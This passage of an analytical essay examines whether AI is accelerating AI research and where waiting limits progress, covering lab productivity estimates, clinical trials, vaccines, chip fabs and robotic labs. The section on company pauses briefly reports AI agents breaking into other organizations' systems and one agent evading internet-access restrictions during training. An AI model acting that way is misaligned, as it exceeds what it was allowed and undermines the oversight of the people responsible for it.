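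But the time between completed models measures throughput, not how long each one took to develop. If Anthropic had started Model 3 only after learning from the finished Model 2, its development cycle would have been two months or less. If each model took five months and the company started a new one every six weeks, the models would have appeared just as often, but Model 3 would have started before anyone could learn from the finished Model 2. The models' start dates would distinguish these cases, and they are part of the cycle-time data that Ord wants companies to report.

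### If staff really were twelve times as productive

METR also collected estimates from Anthropic's employees. In informal Slack polls, those who used the strongest internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that gain.

Amdahl's law can connect the 12-fold gain to the 1.9-fold rise in the company's pace. Solving the formula for *p*, the share of the original time that the accelerated work took, gives

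p = (1 − 1/S) / (1 − 1/s) = (1 − 1/1.9) / (1 − 1/12) ≈ 0.52

About 52% of the time would have been in work that AI made 12 times as fast, and the other 48% in work that took as long as before. If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, it would have made the company 1.72 times as fast, and the 52% would fall to 46%.

The result is sensitive to both numbers. The table shows how much of the original time would not have become any faster.

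| Rise in the company's pace | Staff 2 times as productive | 4 times | 12 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 43% | 62% | 69% | 71% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 56% | 64% | 67% |
| 1.9 | 5% | 37% | 48% | 53% |
| 2.8 | Impossible | 14% | 30% | 36% |

The last column is the most useful because it doesn't depend on what employees say about themselves. If AI nearly doubled the company's pace and the research otherwise went on as before, at most 53% of the original time was waiting that nobody shortened. The share could be much lower. For example, if researchers became only twice as productive, almost none of the original time was waiting of this kind.

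Some or all of the 48% could be time spent queuing for chips, which more chips would shorten, or time spent on meetings, decisions and reviews by people whom AI has not made faster, rather than waiting for experiments. The research may also have become harder. If every problem had become 6.3 times as hard while staff became 12 times as productive, progress would be 1.9 times as fast with no waiting. Difficulty is unlikely to rise that much within a year, but a smaller increase could explain part of the gap between productivity and progress.

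Amdahl's formula also applies only if Anthropic went through the same steps in less time. It might instead have gained more from each step, as Gustafson's users did when they ran larger problems in the same time. If a development cycle used to take six months, the company could nearly double its pace either by cutting the cycle to just over three months or by keeping it at six months and improving each model almost twice as much. In the second case, every wait could be as long as it was in 2024.

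The two numbers also measure slightly different changes. The 12-fold gain compares work in October 2026 with work done without AI. The 1.9-fold gain is an average since October 2025, relative to a period when Anthropic's researchers already used AI.

If the 48% were fixed, Anthropic would be close to its maximum pace. The accelerated work would now take up only 8% of the remaining time, so doubling productivity again, to 24-fold, would raise the company's pace from 1.9 to 1.98 times the old rate. Even instant work would raise it only to 2.07. METR could test the assumption by repeating its assessment in a year. If it found a pace three times the old rate, either the supposedly fixed part must have shrunk or each cycle must have started to produce more.

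### What a productivity estimate measures

METR treats the Slack polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae, because employees answered with little effort and because one person's gain is not the company's gain. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February risk report. It objected to the sample size, the wording and the coarse questions, and pointed to its own research on how badly people answer such questions. (The developers in METR's trial of early-2025 tools had misjudged even whether AI saved them time.)

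Even a careful survey answer can mean several things. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to an earlier survey result, Redwood Research asks Anthropic to say what question employees answered and how long they spent on it. It also asks the company's leaders to estimate something more precise, such as how much faster a researcher's own work goes.

Suppose a researcher uses AI to make twelve charts in an hour, and each would have taken an hour by hand. Output per hour is 12 times higher. But without AI, the researcher would have made only the two most useful charts, which would have taken two hours. AI has therefore saved one hour and added ten less useful charts. One person might reasonably report a 12-fold gain and another a twofold gain.

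Waiting creates a similar gap. If an experiment takes 12 hours to code and 48 hours to run, the researcher has a result after 60 hours. An AI that writes the code in one hour makes the researcher 12 times as productive at coding, but the result still takes 49 hours, which is only 1.2 times as fast. A researcher who starts other experiments while waiting may not notice how little sooner each result arrives. Anthropic could measure this gap without relying on researchers' opinions by recording when they propose each experiment, when it starts running and when it finishes.

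### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls the increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much more research each person must have been doing to produce that much code. He assumed that the code was no wordier than before 2025 and that each line was just as useful. Under these assumptions, every economic model he tried gave a researcher uplift above 2 from coding agents alone. He presents this as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree.

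A simple case shows why the inference is surprising. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the day coding and half deciding what to test, and every project needs a fixed amount of each. If coding became instant, the researcher could spend the whole day deciding what to test and finish twice as many projects, so code output could at most double. If coding had taken up seven-eighths of the day instead, code output could rise eightfold, but the number of finished projects would rise eightfold too.

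The proportions can also be flexible, so that researchers use more code per project once code is easier to produce. If a 1% increase in code raises research output by half a percent, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the output. If it raises output by only a third of a percent, eight times the code only doubles output.

The argument is weakest in its premise about the value of each line. The GitHub study by Demirer and his co-authors suggested that AI-written lines may be worth much less on average. A commenter on Kwa's note described another possibility: when code is easier to produce, a team may test many more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before. The extra tests would then add a lot of code but little progress.

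Kwa's uplift also measures how much a researcher gets done, not how soon a result arrives. If the uplift were exactly 2 and Anthropic's pace had risen 1.9-fold, fixed waiting could be at most 5%, according to the table above. With the 12-fold gain from the Slack polls, it could be up to 48% for the same rise in pace. Until somebody measures the uplift better, nobody can tell from the growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores how long its researchers wait.

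### What insiders say holds them back

Interviews could show which waits researchers notice. The five people Forethought interviewed in 2024 mostly named how long experiments take to run. METR held about three times as many interviews at Anthropic and could compare what people said with internal data. But the interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and METR's main published finding from them is about autonomy rather than waiting. METR found that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people, not by doing whole projects alone.

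KSL reports that METR understands AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Anthropic's researchers described signs that this could change soon. This limitation matters for waiting time because an AI assistant's work often stops until a person responds.

OpenAI has published similar evidence about its own agents. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

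How long an intervention delays an agent depends on when it happens. Suppose an agent starts six hours of work at 6 p.m. and needs an answer from a person after two hours. If someone replies at once, the agent finishes at midnight. If nobody replies until 9 a.m., it finishes at 1 p.m., 19 hours after it started, even though the person may spend only five minutes on the reply. The number of interventions is the same in both cases, but OpenAI could use its logs to find out how long its agents sat idle.

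In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam is more skeptical that company research has sped up. He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His reading doesn't directly contradict METR's estimate, which covers well-specified tasks at a different company. Models could be improving quickly on tasks with clear answers while improving little on research that needs judgment, as the shadow evaluations also suggested. If so, the quality of research decisions might be the next limit on progress, and shorter experiments would help less than Anthropic's benchmark scores suggest.

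### Delays that companies choose

Some waiting in 2026 came from a security incident rather than from experiments or busy colleagues. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

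Anthropic also stopped some work after its models breached three organizations during misconfigured tests. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

A two-week pause adds about 8% to a six-month development cycle, but almost half to a one-month cycle. So if safety checks and repairs continue to take a fixed time, they will take up a growing share of the cycle as everything else gets faster. A company also loses more progress with each day of delay when it is moving faster. At 1.9 times the old pace, a complete two-week stop loses as much progress as Anthropic used to make in almost four weeks.

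But neither company stopped completely. Anthropic paused only some kinds of training and finished Models 3 and 4 between August and October. Researchers could also write code, study earlier results and run other experiments during the pause. The delay to the next model depends on whether the paused work was on the critical path, and neither company has published a schedule that would show this.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. The pause covered other training, evaluation and tool use by the company's most capable models. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company will resume training only when it is confident it has additional safeguards. The length of the pause therefore depends partly on how quickly OpenAI can build and test those safeguards.

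AI could shorten such a pause by helping to find and fix the fault. It would help less if the company then had to watch the repaired system for several weeks or wait for an outside evaluator to approve it. In September, during METR's stay at Anthropic, Amodei urged AI companies to slow down more generally so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. If companies acted on it, they would deliberately add waiting time that faster researchers or more chips would not remove.

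## Experiments that must run in real time outside the computer

Companies can end a pause they have chosen, but they have less control over how long a patient takes to recover, a wafer takes to pass through a chip factory, or a protein takes to form. Kelly thought such waits would keep any AI from transforming science overnight, while Amodei expected AI to find ways around many of them. Medicine, chipmaking and laboratory automation provide case histories of attempts to shorten them.

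### Trials that end after enough events

A clinical trial usually gives a new treatment to one group of patients and a placebo or an older treatment to another. Many trials end after a set number of events, such as heart attacks or deaths. That number depends mainly on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. As *Innovating Clinical Trials for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* explains, it doesn't depend on how many people take part or how long the trial follows them. For two equal groups and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the usual formula is

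events needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln h)²

Here h is the hazard ratio, the rate of events with the treatment divided by the rate without it. *Design of a randomised, placebo-controlled, double-blind multicentre study*, the protocol for a trial of whether the drug colchicine prevents knee and hip replacements, assumes a hazard ratio of 0.75. The formula then gives 380 events, the same number as in the protocol. A trial of a drug that halved the rate would need only 66 events. If AI found more effective drugs, their trials could be shorter even without changes to how trials work.

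The time needed to collect the events is roughly

average follow-up = events needed / (participants × events per person per year)

*Aspirin and Simvastatin Combination for Cardiovascular Events Prevention Trial in Diabetes (ACCEPT-D)* gives real numbers for this calculation. Its planners needed 515 patients to have a vascular event such as a heart attack or stroke. They wanted to enrol 5,170 people and expected 2.5% of them to have an event each year, so the average follow-up would be

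515 / (5,170 × 0.025) ≈ 4.0 years

Enrolment was to take 18 months, so the average patient would join nine months after the first. That brings the total to about 4.7 years, close to the five years the planners expected. The table shows the effect of enrolling more patients over the same 18 months.

| Participants | Average follow-up | From first patient to last event |
|---|---|---|
| 5,170 | 4.0 years | 4.7 years |
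| 10,340 | 2.0 years | 2.7 years |
| 20,680 | 1.0 year | 1.7 years |

Four times as many participants would make the trial 2.7 times as fast, though the organizers would have to find and pay for many more hospitals. The calculation assumes that the treatment works equally well from the first day. If its benefit took three years to appear, the largest trial would end too early and might show no benefit.

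The organizers of the colchicine trial use the same relationship in reverse. They limit the trial to 4.5 years and adjust the number of patients once they see how quickly people join and how often participants need surgery.

### Trials that have to wait for a date

Recruiting more participants saves much less time when a trial measures five-year survival. *Sample size* gives the example of a cancer treatment that might raise five-year survival from 20% to 28%. A trial needs about 600 patients in each group for a 90% chance of detecting that difference. If hospitals recruit 600 patients a year, enrolling all 1,200 takes two years, and following the last one for five more brings the total to seven. Recruiting four times as fast would cut the total to five and a half years, but no rate of recruitment could cut it below five.

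Researchers can measure survival earlier if they make an assumption about later years, such as that patients face the same risk of death every year. Under that assumption, the survival rates in the example imply that about 72% of patients would be alive after one year on the old treatment and 78% on the new one. Detecting that smaller difference takes about 1,550 patients per group, so a trial 2.6 times as large could give an answer after one year of follow-up. But a treatment that only postpones deaths could improve survival at one year and make no difference at five.

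Some trials may also last longer than necessary. *Recruitment, follow-up and analysis times in clinical trials of cancer treatment* (Haybittle, Alcock and colleagues, 1990) examines a trial of two radiation schedules for throat cancer. Following patients beyond five years, or analyzing the results more than two years after recruitment ended, did not make the results significantly more precise. This finding comes from one trial, but other researchers could easily repeat the analysis on old data.

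### Eleven months to a Covid-19 vaccine

The Covid-19 vaccines show how much time people can save when they try hard. The mumps vaccine, the usual example of a fast vaccine before 2020, took about four years in the 1960s. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine went from final design to US emergency authorization in 340 days.

| Date in 2020 | Days since the design was final | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January | 0 | Moderna and US government scientists settle the vaccine's sequence |
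| 16 March | 63 | First volunteer gets a dose in phase 1, a small safety trial |
| 29 May | 137 | Phase 2 starts, with 600 volunteers |
| 27 July | 196 | Phase 3 starts, with about 30,000 volunteers |
| 30 November | 322 | Moderna applies for authorization |
| 18 December | 340 | The US regulator authorizes emergency use |

Designing the vaccine took two days from when Chinese authorities shared the virus's genome, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. An AI that designed it instantly would have saved less than 1% of the total time. But the two-day design depended on years of earlier research into mRNA vaccines and the coronavirus's spike protein, and better thinking might have shortened that research.

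Most of the saving came from overlapping steps that developers normally take one after another. Phase 2 started 74 days after phase 1, while doctors were still following the first volunteers. Phase 3 started 59 days after that, before phase 2 had finished. *Super-rapid race for saving lives by developing COVID-19 vaccines* notes that Moderna had already produced the doses it needed for the trial. As part of Operation Warp Speed, which aimed to deliver 300 million doses by January 2021, the US government also paid companies to manufacture vaccines for the public before anyone knew whether they worked. The government would have lost that money if a vaccine had failed, but manufacturing didn't have to wait for the trial results.

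Phase 3 could not be shortened in the same way. Volunteers received their second dose 28 days after the first, and the US regulator wanted half of them to have at least two months of follow-up after the second dose. Those two waits account for about 88 of the 144 days between the start of phase 3 and authorization.

The pandemic shortened the rest of the wait because infections were so common that 196 volunteers had fallen ill with Covid-19 by the final analysis, 185 of them in the placebo group. If infections had been a tenth as common, the trial would have needed about ten times as many people or ten times as long to collect the same number of cases. Researchers can avoid waiting for natural infections by deliberately infecting volunteers in a challenge trial. Britain started the first one for Covid-19 in March 2021, after regulators had authorized several vaccines.

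### Measuring something that happens sooner

A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Doctors can measure blood pressure within weeks instead of counting strokes for years, or check whether a tumor shrinks instead of waiting to see how long the patient lives. The amount of HIV in a patient's blood has worked well as a surrogate, allowing companies to test new HIV drugs in months. Similarly, developers can train an AI on first-day sales when the real result of a campaign takes a month.

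A treatment can improve a surrogate measurement without helping the patient, and can even do harm. After a heart attack, people with certain irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed those heartbeats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

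Researchers need trials that measure both the surrogate and the final outcome to find out whether the surrogate is reliable. A surrogate that is reliable for one kind of drug may not be reliable for another, for example if the new drug has a harmful side effect that the surrogate doesn't capture. Surrogates therefore save more time in testing another drug of a familiar kind than in testing the first drug of a new kind. An AI that discovered an entirely new kind of treatment would often have to wait for the final outcome at least once.

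### Chips, factories and power

A new AI chip passes through several slow steps before a researcher can use it.

Designing a leading AI chip usually takes two years or more. Nvidia announces a new generation about once a year only because its teams work on several at a time. In the mid-2010s, Google designed and manufactured its first AI chip, the TPU, and deployed it in its data centers within 15 months, which was unusually fast.

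After the design is final, an advanced chip typically spends three to five months in the factory, plus several weeks in packaging and testing. The factory builds up the circuit on a silicon wafer in about 80 patterned layers. At 1.2 days per layer, this takes about 96 days. Much of that time is spent queueing, because the machines are so expensive that factories keep them busy almost all the time, and each batch has to wait for its turn. A customer can pay to move an urgent batch to the front, which may cut the time by about half, but this works only as long as most batches aren't urgent.

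Suppose a company spends 24 months designing a chip and 4 months having it made. If AI cut the design to one month, the total would fall from 28 months to 5. Each time the chips came back with a serious fault, making corrected ones would take another four months, so an AI that designed quickly but carelessly could lose much of the time it saved.

Increasing the total supply of chips takes longer because it eventually requires new factories. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in April 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024, about three and a half years later. Its factory in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes less advanced chips, took two years and eight months, from April 2022 to December 2024. Builders first have to finish a very clean, vibration-free building. Engineers then install hundreds of machines and adjust the process until enough of the chips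 work. TSMC blamed part of the delay in Arizona on a shortage of skilled workers, which is not a physical limit on how fast a factory can be built.

Companies can build data centers much faster. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 AI chips in Memphis in 122 days and doubled the number in another 92. It used an empty factory instead of a new building, and it brought in mobile gas turbines because the local grid could not yet supply enough power. Environmental groups objected that it was running the turbines without the necessary air permits.

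Few sites can copy all of that. A large site normally needs a new grid connection, which can take years because the utility has to study the effect on the grid, get permission for new lines and build them. Large transformers often take two years or more to arrive. By 2025, buyers of large gas turbines also faced waits of several years because manufacturers' order books were full. A buyer may be able to pay to move up the queue, but reducing the wait for everyone requires new turbine and transformer factories.

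### What software can do in the meantime

AI progress can continue while a chip factory is under construction. A company can run a better algorithm on chips it already owns, and existing factories keep supplying more. A long lead time delays chips from a new order but doesn't reduce deliveries from earlier orders.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, give rough rates that help to estimate how much software alone could achieve. Each year, hardware provides about 1.5 times as much computing for the money, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. Multiplied together, these make effective computing grow about 11-fold a year. Over the three years it might take to build a chip factory, effective computing would grow about 1,400-fold if all three trends continued. With no new chips at all, better algorithms would still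 multiply it by

3 × 3 × 3 = 27

On a logarithmic scale, that is about 45% of the total growth.

The estimate may be too high, because researchers found those algorithms while their supply of chips was growing quickly. Some of the improvements also needed large experiments, which a company without new chips could run less often. The estimate could instead be too low if AI speeds up the search for better algorithms. Either way, the lead time for a new factory limits only one source of progress. Genewein and colleagues leave out robotics and most physical interfaces, though they expect both to matter a great deal, so their figures are of little use for estimating progress in laboratories.

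### Laboratories that run themselves

A self-driving laboratory uses robots to run experiments and software to choose the next ones. Published results often emphasize throughput. *Infrastructure First* (2026) mentions a system that can make up to 6,048 thin films a day, while a chemist doing organic synthesis by hand rarely runs more than about ten reactions a day. Nanowerk (2025) describes a laboratory called Rainbow that runs up to 1,000 experiments a day on quantum dots, which are tiny light-emitting crystals. That averages one every 86 seconds, but several robots work at once, so a single experiment may take much longer.

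Another quantum-dot laboratory increased its data output far more than it shortened its experimental campaigns. Earlier systems sat idle for up to an hour while each reaction finished, according to NC State (2025). The university's engineers instead kept changing the mixture as it flowed through a tube and measured it every half second, which gave them more data without making the chemicals react faster. This produced over 100 times as much data in half the time, according to a Materials Research Society conference abstract (MRS, 2025).

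Cycles can be short when the reaction is fast. A newer laboratory at NC State, PoLARIS, makes light-emitting nanoplatelets in tiny flowing droplets and uses the results to adjust the next recipes. It ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, an average of one every six minutes.

Biology has been slower. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks to make a protein more cheaply, using the machinery of cells but no living cells. In six rounds over six months, the system tested 29,527 recipes, or about 160 a day. The best one cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record. The improvement wasn't due to GPT-5 alone, since halfway through, people improved the ingredients and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper that described the previous record.

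The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each. The reactions usually had to incubate for 20 hours, about 4% of a round, though some sat for up to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy. Six incubations in a row would take only five days, so the minimum time set by the chemistry was far shorter than the six months the project took.

Smith and colleagues don't break down the other 96%, but they mention people preparing and loading materials, buying ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and improving the procedure. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) confirms that people had to handle the reagents and improve the protocols. Workers also had to grow bacteria overnight before making the cell extract from them. GLBRC's *‘Self-driving lab’ speeds protein discovery process* puts a single round of protein testing by a human researcher at three to four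 days. That work is different and its batches are far smaller, but the robots' high throughput clearly did not make their rounds short.

Setting up a robot can also be slow. At a US national laboratory, a scientist and an engineer could spend weeks working out the instructions for a single experiment, according to AZoM's *Open Source AutoLabs Tool Speeds Battery Science Innovation at PNNL*. The laboratory built an AI system that translates the scientist's request into instructions for the robot. This delay is time spent waiting for people to do the work, and AI can remove most of it if the instructions are reliable.

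In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent take over another human step, reading each result and choosing the next measurement. Chemists prepared 28 wells of a dye-making reaction and its controls, and the agent decided which to measure next. It once worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher. In a replay of the recorded data, it reached the best well at about its seventh measurement, about half the 14.5 that a random order would have taken on average. In the real campaign, however, the researcher told the agent to measure every well. All the reactions were also ready before the agent began choosing, so the experiment didn't test whether the agent could shorten a full cycle of making and testing.

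Other groups report saving time by running fewer experiments. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) reports that scientists searching for a catalyst needed 5 weeks instead of an estimated 60 when they corrected the machine-learning model by hand as it learned, though nobody did the longer search to check the estimate. *Sustainable Materials Design With Multi‐Modal Artificial Intelligence* reports that a battery project found good electrolytes six times as fast as random search, a method few chemists use.

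Fast experiments can also create a new wait while their results are checked. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for making inorganic materials, became known for making 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days, and *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* still gives that count. A correction to the original paper changed the figure to 36 of 57. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) adds that the corrected result does not establish that the compounds were new to science. In *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, Sisson (2026) reports that people still have to verify what such laboratories produce.

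In medicine, making a candidate can take much less time than testing it. *Autonomous Nanomedicine* describes a device that can produce a new formulation of drug-carrying nanoparticles about every four seconds, but finding out what a formulation does in an animal takes days or weeks. Testing can also be the slow step for materials. Builders normally judge concrete by its strength after 28 days of curing, so even if a robot mixes a thousand recipes a day, the first of these results takes 28 days. Engineers can test after 7 days or cure samples in hot water, but both results are surrogates for the 28-day strength of normally cured concrete.

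### Replacing an experiment with a calculation

A simulation can replace an experiment if scientists know the laws that govern the process, computers can solve the equations at a reasonable cost, and somebody checks the final result against reality. Kelly's doubts about simulated cells concern the first condition. Scientists don't know many of the reactions in a cell or how fast they happen, so a simulation would give wrong answers even on a faster computer.

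Attempts to replace physical tests with simulation have both succeeded and failed in aircraft design. Engineers know the equations of airflow and have good approximations to them, though solving the full equations for a whole airliner still takes far too much computing power. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for its 767, which first flew in 1981. For the 787, almost three decades later, it tested 11, because simulations had eliminated most of the bad designs. This saved money and time, since each wind-tunnel model takes months to build.

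Boeing's simulations of the same aircraft's structure were less successful. In 2009, weeks before the planned first flight, engineers bent the wings of a test airframe and found more strain where the wings join the body than their computer model had predicted. Boeing had to reinforce the joint, and the first flight moved from June to December. The model did not represent the new composite structure accurately enough, even though the laws of mechanics were well understood. If Boeing had skipped the physical test to save a few weeks, it might have found the weakness in flight.

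When scientists don't know the equations well enough, they can fit a model to measurements instead. The engineers who measured quantum dots every half second used their data to build a "digital twin" of the reaction. The software could then search for recipes that produce dots emitting a chosen color. Such a model works best for recipes similar to those in the data, so it can replace an experiment more safely when many similar ones have already been run. Higher throughput can therefore reduce waiting by supplying data for a model that makes some later experiments unnecessary.

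### Nature, money, rules and habit

The table sorts the waits by what mainly causes them. The last column gives the fastest precedent among the cases above.

| Cause | Examples | What shortens the wait | Fastest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | Five-year survival, the response to a vaccine, a 20-hour reaction | A reliable surrogate, a different process or a simulation | 126 days from the first phase 3 volunteer to Moderna's application |
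| Money | Too few trial participants, queues in chip factories, manufacturing only after approval | More capacity, or paying for the next step before the last one succeeds | 122 days to install 100,000 AI chips |
| Rules | Review of a new drug, permits for power lines and turbines | Reviewing data as they arrive, or a lower standard in an emergency | 18 days from Moderna's application to its authorization |
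| Habit | Follow-up that adds no precision, people choosing every next experiment | Measuring what each step contributes, then dropping or automating it | A catalyst found in 5 weeks instead of an estimated 60 |

Many waits have more than one cause. The regulator required two months of follow-up in the vaccine trial, but it chose that period because most serious side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks. Powering a data center takes both equipment and permits, so paying more for turbines doesn't help a site that still needs permission to run them.

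Faster thinking should first shorten the waits caused by habit, because a laboratory can often change its own routine without asking anyone. It can shorten the waits caused by nature only by finding another way to get the answer, and whether there is one depends on the case. The 18-day authorization may be the hardest precedent to repeat. Regulators normally take six months to a year to decide on a new drug, but in December 2020 they accepted less evidence than full approval requires because thousands of people were dying of Covid-19 every day.
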